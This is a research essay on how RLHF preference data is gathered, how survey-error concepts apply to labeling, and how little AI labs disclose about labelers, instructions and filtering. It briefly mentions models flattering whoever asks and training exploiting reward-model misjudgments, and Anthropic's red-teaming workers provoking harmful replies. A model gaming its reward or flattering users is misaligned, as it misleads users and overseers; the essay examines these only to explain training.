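# Reporting gaps in human feedback data and the reproducibility of alignment results

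## How preference data is collected and how survey researchers classify its errors

Preference data records which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. AI developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. The model is fluent by then, but it also reproduces the harmful or useless parts of its training text. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons and train the model towards the kind of answer that people picked. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the comparisons, called labelers, may be contractors, crowdworkers, volunteers or ordinary users.

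Many reported results about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depend on these judgments. To repeat or interpret a finding that a training method made a model more helpful or less harmful, a reader needs to know who judged, what they saw on the screen and what happened to their answers afterwards. Little of this information is published. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data along with the methods behind it. Some data stays unpublished because vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release it. These gaps prevent outsiders from checking a practice, but they don't show that the practice is bad.

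### From a prompt to a trained model

PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, includes the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this comparison as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

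The choice of prompt and the choice of models shape a comparison before the labeler reads the two answers. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the labeler also wrote the prompts, conversing with the model and picking between two possible replies. Other projects separate prompt writing from judging. Lambert treats it as an open question whether one person should do both, because a model might learn to flatter whoever asked the question. PRISM compared models from different developers, whereas a lab training its own model tries to collect judgments on answers from that model or a closely related one, since models differ in how they write and judgments about less similar models transfer less well. Either way, the labeler's choice shows only which answer they preferred, and both may be wrong or both correct.

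Next, the labeler reads the instructions and responds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, describes this step unusually clearly. Participants saw a query with two answers side by side, chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add notes. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not present more personalization as desirable. The instrument is everything a labeler sees while judging, and it varies widely between projects. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, and many chat products offer only a thumbs up or down.

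A lab usually buys comparisons from a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibrating the task, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. If the buyer and vendor keep revising the instructions during collection, there may be no single protocol to publish, and a document released afterwards may describe only the final version.

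The developer then converts the raw responses into training labels. When several people judged the same pair, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments, such as majority vote. Most developers also discard some responses. The memory study removed 151 of its 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior, which left 821 judgments from 87 participants. To test models, it then kept only the "much better" choices, because people who repeated the task after three days had reversed many of their "slightly better" ones. Conversion also loses information, because developers commonly record only which answer won, even when labelers used a scale of five or eight points.

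From these wins and losses the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a labeler should pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, the labeler should pick each about half the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a single reward score has no meaning on its own.

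The formula also treats all labelers as if they had the same preferences. A figure of 73% could come from a group in which everyone mildly prefers A, or from one in which 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring such differences can bias the scores. Readers can tell the two groups apart only with labeler-level data, which links each judgment to an anonymous identifier, and only if labelers judged enough comparable items.

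In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

maximize: average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer from the model in training, π. The term KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far that model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model, π_ref, and τ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty is included because, without it, training tends to find answers that score highly only because the reward model misjudges them. Errors in the original judgments can therefore do more than add noise, since training pushes the model toward whatever scores highly.

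Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For the objective above, the best possible model satisfies r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can fit the language model to the comparisons in one step. DPO still needs prompts, answers, labelers, instructions, and rules for combining and filtering.

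In AI feedback, a second language model compares the answers in place of a human labeler, and a written prompt replaces the labeler's instructions. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, checked 300 sampled prompts and found that AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed nearly 80% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. AI judges are also not always interchangeable. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance to differences among three AI judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. The two results need not conflict, since the tasks differ, but any description of the data should identify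 the judge. According to Lambert, it is unknown how the newest models balance human and AI feedback.

### Total survey error

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have studied what can go wrong between asking people a question and publishing a percentage. Their framework, total survey error, traces the gap between a survey's result and the truth to each step of the survey. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) note in *TED-On* that the framework has no single canonical form. The common version separates representation, which concerns who and what the survey includes, from measurement, which concerns what it records. Doing one well does not correct errors in the other. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses the example of attitudes to online privacy among adults in France. The researcher has to infer each respondent's attitude from their answers, which is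 a problem of measurement, and then infer the attitudes of French adults in general from those of the respondents, which is a problem of representation.

Errors on either arm can be systematic or random. Imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average result and the truth, and variance is the spread of the results around their own average. Mean squared error combines them:

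mean squared error = bias² + variance

A polling method that runs three points too high on average, with a standard deviation of one point, has a mean squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. An unbiased method with a standard deviation of four points has a mean squared error of 16, so the biased method does better. A lab that triples its order of preference data from the same vendor, under the same instructions, reduces the variance but not the bias, so it gets a more precise estimate of what that vendor's annotators choose under those instructions.

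Survey researchers rarely calculate total survey error. *Data Quality*, a lecture from the UK's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM), explains that mean squared error cannot be calculated directly but is useful for thinking about trade-offs. Groves and Lyberg's 2010 review, *Total survey error*, says that most surveys do not do the extra work needed to estimate the separate components, and that the framework's lasting value is at the design stage. Applied to preference data, the framework is therefore a way to find where errors could enter, but it does not measure how bad a dataset is.

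Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) map the framework onto labeling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). They match coverage with missing labelers, sampling with the choice of which labelers to employ, and measurement with whether the label is correct. They also ask about missing items, not only missing people. Their mapping leaves out nonresponse and processing, but the survey definitions from Sen and colleagues and from Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, apply to labeling with little adjustment.

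| Error | In a survey | In preference data | Step of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (representation) | The list used for sampling omits part of the population | The vendor or platform never reaches some people; some kinds of prompt or answer never enter the pool | Recruiting labelers, choosing prompts, sampling answers |
| Nonresponse (representation) | Selected people refuse, or skip questions, and would have answered differently | Labelers decline the task, quit early or skip hard comparisons, and would have chosen differently | From the invitation to the last comparison |
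| Measurement (measurement) | The recorded answer differs from the true one | The recorded choice differs from the judgment that the developer meant to capture | Reading the instructions and choosing |
| Processing (measurement) | Editing, coding or cleaning alters the data | Majority votes, deletions and conversion to a simple win or loss alter the data | Combining, filtering and converting judgments |

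Sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the list it was drawn from, comes between coverage error and nonresponse error. It arises twice in labeling because a preference dataset contains a sample of prompts and answers as well as a sample of people, whereas a poll puts a fixed set of questions to its sample of people. If the pool of prompts contains no medical questions, even excellent labelers cannot provide preferences about them.

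Missing people cause error in a survey only if they would have answered differently from those who took part. Pennay cites the Pew Research Center's finding that response rates for US telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, while weighted surveys that reached both landlines and cell phones stayed accurate on most political, social and economic measures. The same holds for labelers, and readers can only begin to check for this error if the developer reports who was invited and who left.

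Reducing one error can also increase another. NCRM gives the example of survey teams that press reluctant people to take part and get careless answers, trading nonresponse for measurement error. Developers make the opposite trade when they drop labelers who seem careless. Their data may become more consistent, but if the dropped labelers also held different views, the data represents those views less well.

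Some measurement errors arise before labeling begins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Survey researchers would call this a validity problem, because the question does not capture one agreed concept. RLHF rests on the assumptions that people have a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining judgments recovers the right signal when labelers disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions are plausible when one answer is clearly better, as in the question about South Africa's president. They doubt them for contested or unfamiliar matters, on which people may make up a preference on the spot.

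### Labeling as a kind of survey

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues for applying survey research to data labeling. A labeling screen looks like a web survey, with a question and a closed set of answers. The mental work is similar too. Survey respondents have to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to one of the options, and they take shortcuts at each stage. If labelers do the same, decades of research on wording, order and fatigue are relevant to training data. Surveys and labeling also both need accurate answers from a suitable range of people, because labels can be biased when the traits that lead someone to take up labeling also affect the labels they give.

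Eckman, Plank and Kreuter concede that labeling differs from answering a survey. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, whereas labelers judge long runs of similar items and often choose when to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labelers mostly judge something outside themselves, although human feedback for RLHF often does ask for personal opinion. The largest difference is purpose, because a pollster estimates the share of a population that holds a view, while a developer wants patterns that predict how new items would be labeled.

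*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses part of this contrast in symbols. In a survey, the answer that person i gives on occasion t is Y_it = μ_i + ε_it, where μ_i is the person's true value and ε_it is error. In conventional labeling, the label that person i gives to item j is Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt, so the true value belongs to the item. On that model, two labelers who disagree about who South Africa's president is cannot both be right. The model fits badly when the question is which of two condolence messages sounds kinder, so Chew and colleagues extend it to let each labeler have their own true value. They also offer a test of which version suits a dataset, but they tried it on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, not on preference data. The choice of version affects how errors are counted, because disagreement is evidence of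 measurement error if labelers share a true value but may only reflect their different opinions if they don't.

A simulation gives some reason to think that the mix of labelers matters even when the goal is prediction rather than estimating a population share. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split evenly between people more and less inclined to call a tweet offensive, then trained classifiers on labels from balanced and unbalanced groups. In the most unbalanced data, nine of the twelve labels on each tweet came from the less sensitive type. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the true shares, and the error grew as the two types differed more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the labelers were simulated, there were only two types,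 and results for the rarer category of hate speech were unstable. If the pattern carries over to reward models, an unbalanced group of labelers could leave the winner of most comparisons unchanged while distorting the gap between scores, which represents the size of the win.

None of this establishes which population the labelers should match. A pollster can choose a population, such as US adults, and compare the sample with the census. For a model, the possible populations include its current users, everyone its answers affect, and the people of whichever country regulates it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge in a footnote that they don't address the question, and the 2026 AAPOR course still includes it without an answer.

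Labelers do different jobs in different projects, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the standard is the designers' opinion and no outside population matters. They may supply evidence, which calls for experts if the question is whether an answer is true, and for a cross-section of the community if the question is what the community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, which Coyne thinks requires a random or representative selection of the public. A group of trained contractors could be ideal for the first job but badly unsuited to the last. If a developer publishes labelers' ages and nationalities but not what the labelers were there to do, readers can't judge whether the sample was suitable.

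"Representative" means different things in survey research and machine learning. Eckman and colleagues explain in the AAPOR course that survey researchers want groups to appear at their true frequency, while machine learning researchers often oversample rare cases so that a model learns to handle them. A prompt collection full of unusual medical questions may poorly reflect what users ask but still be sensible to train on. Readers therefore need to know whether a collection was meant to reflect actual use or to cover rare cases.

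### What it means to reproduce an alignment result

Reproducing an alignment result can mean retraining on the released data, re-collecting the judgments, or repeating the protocol with other people. Each requires different information and tests something different.

Retraining uses the original judgments and code to check whether they produce a similar model. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US report on scientific practice, uses "reproducibility" only for this kind of work, where the data, code and conditions of analysis stay the same. Retraining can reveal a programming error or an unreported training setting, but it can't reveal coverage, nonresponse or measurement errors because it reuses the data that contain them. If the release contains only the final labels, retraining also reproduces the effects of filtering.

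Re-collection means gathering new judgments by the published protocol, from the same kind of labelers, to see whether they match the original ones. The National Academies call a study with newly collected data and similar methods a replication. Re-collection requires the instructions, the screen, the recruitment rules, the rules for discarding responses, and the prompts and answers. If the answers came from an intermediate version of a model and the developer neither released them nor kept that version, a second team has to start with different pairs, which will cause some of any disagreement with the original judgments.

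Researchers can also repeat the same task with a deliberately different group of labelers, such as the model's users instead of contractors, or people in another country. This tests what the National Academies call generalizability. A different result does not necessarily count against the original study, which may have been right about its own labelers. But if the second team does not know who those labelers were, it cannot be sure whether it has carried out a re-collection or studied a new population. If its judgments disagree with the original ones, it cannot tell whether preferences are unstable or the two groups of labelers differ.

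## What AI labs disclose about their human feedback

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines how much labs publish about their preference data, based on the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents were research papers, technical reports, and the system cards and model cards that companies release alongside a new model. Chalkidis asked the same ten questions about each family, then graded the information on each release from 0 (none) to 4 (complete by open-science standards).

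| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What aims should the model learn? | Nearly always helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness |
| Who chose those aims? | Most likely the developers; no statement for half of the families |
| Which aim comes first in a conflict? | A few instructions in early papers, little since |
| What form does the labeling take? | Mostly described: labelers compare or rank two or more answers |
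| How does the company hire, select and train labelers? | Detailed for a few early models, very thin for recent ones |
| Where do the prompts come from? | Largely undocumented |
| Which judgments does the company discard? | Largely undocumented |
| How much preference data is there? | Roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons in the earliest work, over a million for Llama 2, often no figure |
| How does training use the data? | Well described at first, missing for Claude 4 and GPT-5 |
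| Does the company publish the data? | Only Anthropic did, for an early model |

Only early releases of GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades. Labs document the form of the labeling better than any other item, but still unevenly. For Gemma, Chalkidis found little more than a statement that Google "collected pairs of preferences from human raters".

*Decoding Alignment* is a single-author working paper that covers releases up to August 2025. Its overview lists millions of comparisons for Qwen 2.5, for example, but its detailed entry for Qwen gives no figure. Chalkidis also warns that he may have missed details in the appendices of 100-page reports. The decline over time is therefore a safer finding than any single grade. The ten questions also don't cover how a lab combines several labelers' judgments of the same item, or how much of the feedback came from people rather than other models,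 both of which matter for reproduction.

### OpenAI from InstructGPT to GPT-5

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still one of the fullest accounts any large lab has given of its human feedback. As Chalkidis recounts, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. It screened them largely for agreement with its researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better. About 53% of the labelers were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

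These details affect how a reader should interpret the results. If a lab picks labelers because they agree with its researchers, that selection partly explains any later agreement between the two groups. Selecting labelers this way is reasonable if their job is to extend the designers' judgment, the first of the three jobs that Coyne distinguishes. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model was aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", not to human values in general.

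The paper also describes how OpenAI collected the feedback. Labelers saw between four and nine answers to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, flagged problems such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. OpenAI encouraged ties but dropped them when it split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded at most 36 comparisons. It published the final version of the labelers' guidelines, which had changed during the project. Most prompts came from people using OpenAI's models through its online Playground, and OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information.

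About 10,000 prompts came from the hired labelers and 41,000 from customers, and Chalkidis asks how customers could have supplied comparisons without training. More likely, customers only wrote their prompts and the hired labelers judged the answers, which fits the paper's own description of where its prompts came from.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. It said it had collected "additional labeled comparison data" for its reward models and mixed in some machine-generated comparisons about hallucinations, but Chalkidis found nothing new about labelers, prompts or filtering. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the models to follow its safety policies and to be less sycophantic. Chalkidis found no account of what, if anything, human judgments contributed.

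### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four entry tests for labelers. One took 50 minutes and checked grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Another had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers, and they had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%) to pass. Candidates also had to write answers to at least six prompts. Chalkidis cautions that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers for the model to imitate. But *Llama 2* introduces them as a way to choose people for "our different data collection tasks", and one test involved ranking, so people who compared answers probably took them too.

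According to Chalkidis, Llama 2's labelers made about 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, they wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each.

Unlike most developers, Meta used the strength of each preference in training. It did so with a margin, m, that it subtracted from the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

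P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − m)))

When the reward model scores the preferred response, A, one point above the other, the probability assigned to A is about 0.73 without a margin but only 0.5 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin keeps pushing the two scores further apart. Stronger preferences got larger margins, so retraining the reward model on wins and losses alone would not reproduce the original procedure.

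Chalkidis could not find how many people made the 1.4 million choices for Llama 2, or any information about their ages, countries or education. The Llama 2 paper does describe how candidates qualified, but the InstructGPT paper provides a good deal more information about its small group of labelers.

For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which labelers could edit the chosen answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers (edited, chosen and rejected). It also removed comparisons in which the two answers were similar. Labelers probably disagree most about similar answers, so agreement would tend to look higher if measured after this removal than before it. Meta described further cleaning, such as deleting overly apologetic answers, but Chalkidis could not tell whether that applied to the preference data or only to the example answers. He found no count of comparisons and nothing new about the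 labelers. Meta reported that by then "most of our training data is model-generated".

### Four developers in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Three indicators concern data that people create or annotate for the model: the data's five largest sources, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

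Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek scored zero on all three. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) explains these scores in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, *Google Transparency Report*, *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which quote the companies' own documents and replies. The table is based on the reports' quotations about acquiring and processing data.

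| | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | o3 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels | "data-labeling services and paid contractors", plus internal teams | No description of the labelers | "our users or human trainers and researchers" | "human annotators", for example answers |
| Instructions | None | None | None | None |
| Aggregation | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
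| Filtering | "deduplication and classification" | Deduplication, safety and quality filtering | "rigorous filtering" | Removal of answers that were hard to read |
| Human and AI feedback | No shares | "human and critic feedback", no shares | No mention | No mention |

The rows on aggregation and on the balance between human and AI feedback are weaker evidence than the others, because the Index has no indicator for either and a company may have written about them elsewhere. The filtering statements are of little use for preference data, because they describe training data in general or, in DeepSeek's case, a few thousand worked examples of reasoning. Readers can't tell from them whether a company dropped any labelers or comparisons.

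Anthropic gave the most detail of the four about its workforce. It wrote that workers on data platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and it published wellbeing standards for the vendors that employ them. It still scored zero on labor practices because the indicator also requires disclosing pay and location. It scored zero on instructions because, as Stanford CRFM explains, outsiders can't tell whether the instructions from its early research are still in use. Google cited a guideline that companies should "provide verified instructions and/or training materials for workers to follow", but disclosed none of the instructions.

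Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada (2025) report in *The Human Cost of DeepSeek* that DeepSeek claims to have only 32 annotators and suggests that its chief executive labels data too. They argue that this conflicts with documented evidence and with China's large low-wage labeling industry. Their memo is openly critical of the company, and DeepSeek could have a small in-house team and also use outside vendors. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without the names of its suppliers.

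All four companies' entries describe models from 2025 that newer ones have since superseded. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* describes a passage in the system card for the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 about welfare standards that Anthropic sets through contracts with data platforms. That would be similar to the Claude 4 disclosure, but a model wrote the summary and no person checked it, so it is only weak evidence that little has changed.

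The 13 companies scored an average of 31% on data acquisition, the group of 12 indicators that includes the three on human data. IBM earned every point in the group, which shows that a company can meet the standard. But a company can earn a point without telling readers much. The Index awards the labor practices point to a developer that says it does not know how its labelers are treated, and in the 2024 edition several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labor.

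The average total score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. But the fall is poor evidence about human feedback in particular, because only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, the researchers made several others stricter, and the set of companies changed. The zeros are more reliable, because two people scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89% of them. For the six companies that submitted no report, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team also used an AI agent to search for anything it had missed. On data, computing power and other inputs, the agent found extra material for at most one indicator per company.

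### Behavior specifications are not labeler instructions

Companies publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about the people who judge that behavior. In Wan and colleagues' scoring, companies averaged 67% for policies on model behavior, more than double their average for data acquisition. Anthropic scored 100% for model behavior policies and 25% for data acquisition, while OpenAI scored 75% and 8%.

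A published behavior specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is not a substitute for the missing instructions, as the early papers show. InstructGPT's labelers worked with the same three aims throughout, but OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Readers could not have inferred either order from the aims alone.

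According to Chalkidis, crowdworkers in Anthropic's early work on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and then chose the *more* harmful of two answers. A second team that knew only that Anthropic wanted a harmless model would probably have asked its labelers to choose the less harmful one. Anthropic also gave the workers no strict definitions and mostly let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", so a detailed statement of principles would not have described how they made their choices.

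With AI feedback, a developer can put its principles directly into the judge's prompt, so the judging instructions can be closer to those principles than they are with human feedback. Readers would still need to see that prompt.

### Why labs withhold the details, and the replies

Some of the silence may not be deliberate. Chalkidis suggests that reports now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, that labs may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and that AI feedback has replaced much of it. He doesn't rule out secrecy, and he worries that silence hides the labor of poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. The innocent explanations are plausible, but a lab could still say in one sentence that its procedure hasn't changed since its last paper, or report what proportion of its feedback comes from AI.

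When labs give a reason for withholding details, it is most often competition. Anthropic told the Index that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various vendors, and that further details are proprietary. This reason has some merit, because good instructions take months of revision and a rival could copy them quickly. Wan and colleagues reply that disclosure varies so much between companies that it must be largely a matter of choice, and they point to IBM. But IBM is a limited example, because it sells mainly to other businesses and puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it may have less to lose than a company competing to build the strongest model. A better reply is that competition justifies some omissions much more than others. A rival would probably gain little from learning how many people labeled the data, how often they agreed, or what share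 of judgments the lab discarded.

Google cites security, arguing that detailed reporting gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating its training data. This makes sense for web pages, which an attacker could alter before Google collects them, and perhaps for the names of vendors, whose workforce an attacker might try to join. It is a weak reason to withhold age ranges or the rule for combining judgments. Wan and colleagues observe that Google and Anthropic, which both cite security to justify other omissions, disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that topic. Both companies evidently accept that a general description can be safe where a detailed one would not be.

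Confidentiality clauses in vendors' contracts limit what a company can disclose, but they don't require it to say nothing. The Index generally awards a point to a company that says a contract prevents disclosure and clearly describes the obligation. None of the four developers did this for its human-generated data.

None of the labs cited labelers' privacy as a reason for withholding information. Privacy would justify withholding names, or combinations of traits that could identify someone in a small group, but labs can also disclose less detailed data. OpenAI reported the demographics of its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors as percentages, and the Index covers only countries that supply at least a quarter of the workers.

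Finally, people might game published rules. Applicants could rehearse for a screening test like Llama 2's, and labelers who knew which checks could get their work rejected could satisfy those and be careless about everything else. Labs can avoid most of this by keeping the test questions private and releasing the instructions after collection ends.

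## What public preference datasets document

Labs keep most of their preference data private, so outside researchers depend on the few datasets that labs and universities have released. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes et al., 2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, lists six of these datasets but covers only how developers collected the judgments, on which platform and in what format. The datasets appeared well documented in the survey's table, where only one detail is marked "N/A" for not found, the platform behind two summarization contests from 2008 and 2009. But the entry for OpenAI's comparisons of summaries lists only Upwork as the platform, although OpenAI also hired through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge.

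### Seven datasets under one coding rule

A team that wants to re-collect judgments needs to know much more than which platform the original project used. The table below covers seven practices in seven datasets of human judgments. It leaves out datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI judge.

A practice counts as disclosed if the developers published the rule or material, so that another team could repeat or check the step. It counts as partly disclosed if they described the step but left out something the other team would need, and as "at least partly" disclosed if their paper may give more detail elsewhere. "Not found" means that the practice appears in neither the paper's account of data collection nor the notes released with the data. "Not examined" means that the practice was not coded, which is not evidence of a gap.

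The entries for the summaries come from the data collection appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and the notes in OpenAI's repository of the same name (2020). Those for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Those for Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from Meta, come from the main text of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The entries for PRISM come from that paper's comparison with earlier datasets.

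| Dataset | Labeler recruitment | Full instructions | Judgments per item | Ties and skips | Aggregation rule | Filtering rule | Labeler-level data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | At least partly: suppliers named, pass mark missing | At least partly: excerpt | Disclosed: usually one | At least partly: ties left out of agreement rates | At least partly: most items need none | At least partly: "dataset cleaning" unexplained | Disclosed |
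| HH-RLHF | Partly: platforms named, selection intuitive | Partly: short version in full, long version in excerpts | Disclosed: one | Partly: near-ties dropped, no count, nothing on skips | None needed | Partly: no criterion for bans | Not found |
| OpenAssistant | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
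| HelpSteer3-Preference | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| PRISM | Not examined | Not examined | Disclosed: one | Not examined | None needed | Not examined | Disclosed |
| Community Alignment | At least partly: pay stated, platform unnamed | Not examined | Disclosed: ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Not examined | Disclosed: judgments kept separate | At least partly: checks named, no cutoffs | Disclosed |

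Other researchers' remarks don't give enough information to code any cell in the three uncoded rows. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAssistant as mostly English and Spanish, with an unrepresentative group of labelers. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer releases as the largest recent human preference datasets published for models.

### What users can reconstruct

Public preference datasets differ most clearly in labeler-level data. Each of the 64,832 summary comparisons that OpenAI released includes an anonymous labeler code, a confidence rating and the name of the model behind each summary. In one record, about a Reddit post on a car accident in the Netherlands, the labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, and noted "Unclear what happened" for the human-written one. The labeler still chose that summary, with a confidence of 8 on a nine-point scale.

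With records like this, a user can count how often two labelers agreed on a shared item, or remove one labeler and retrain. The user can also check whether labelers' standards shifted over months of work. Stiennon and colleagues did this by including comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The rate at which labelers preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant. Users can't connect any judgment to a labeler's age or nationality, though, because OpenAI's survey of its labelers, which only 21 of them answered, was anonymous.

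HH-RLHF came out two years later and allows none of these checks on individual labelers. Zhang and colleagues record that it does not separate judgments by labeler, and they give the typical number of conversations per labeler as "Unknown". They also list 115 labelers, which is probably too low. The demographic survey by Bai and colleagues covers 115 general workers and a separate group of 28 "select" workers who received the high-priority tasks, and the listed total seems to include only the general workers. How unevenly the labelers contributed matters more than their total number. When Anthropic picked its first select workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Nobody outside the company can test whether a model trained on HH-RLHF mainly reflects those 20 people's tastes.

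OpenAI and Anthropic both name the platforms they hired through, but neither fully describes its recruitment. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues kept labelers who passed "a minimum threshold for speed and agreement with us", without giving the threshold. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues picked select workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, which they found "quite easy to evaluate intuitively". Another team could not apply either test from these descriptions. Zhang and colleagues refer only to "a data labeling platform", but report pay of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the labeler's country and education.

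The entries for instructions are based on Stiennon and colleagues' description of their published instructions as an excerpt. The excerpt lists six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. According to the excerpt, labelers would learn how to trade these off "through practice and feedback on our website", so even the complete document would have left out part of what guided them. A team re-collecting these judgments would need to know which answers OpenAI's researchers marked as right during training.

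HH-RLHF appears to have one judgment per item, an inference from the phrase "a crowdworker then labels the response" in a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022). PRISM also has one labeler per prompt. A single judgment needs no aggregation rule, but users cannot tell a labeler's mistake from a real difference of opinion. Community Alignment is much better for this purpose, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several labelers judged the same prompts, apart from one built for safety evaluation. That claim looks too strong, since OpenAI drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool in 2020.

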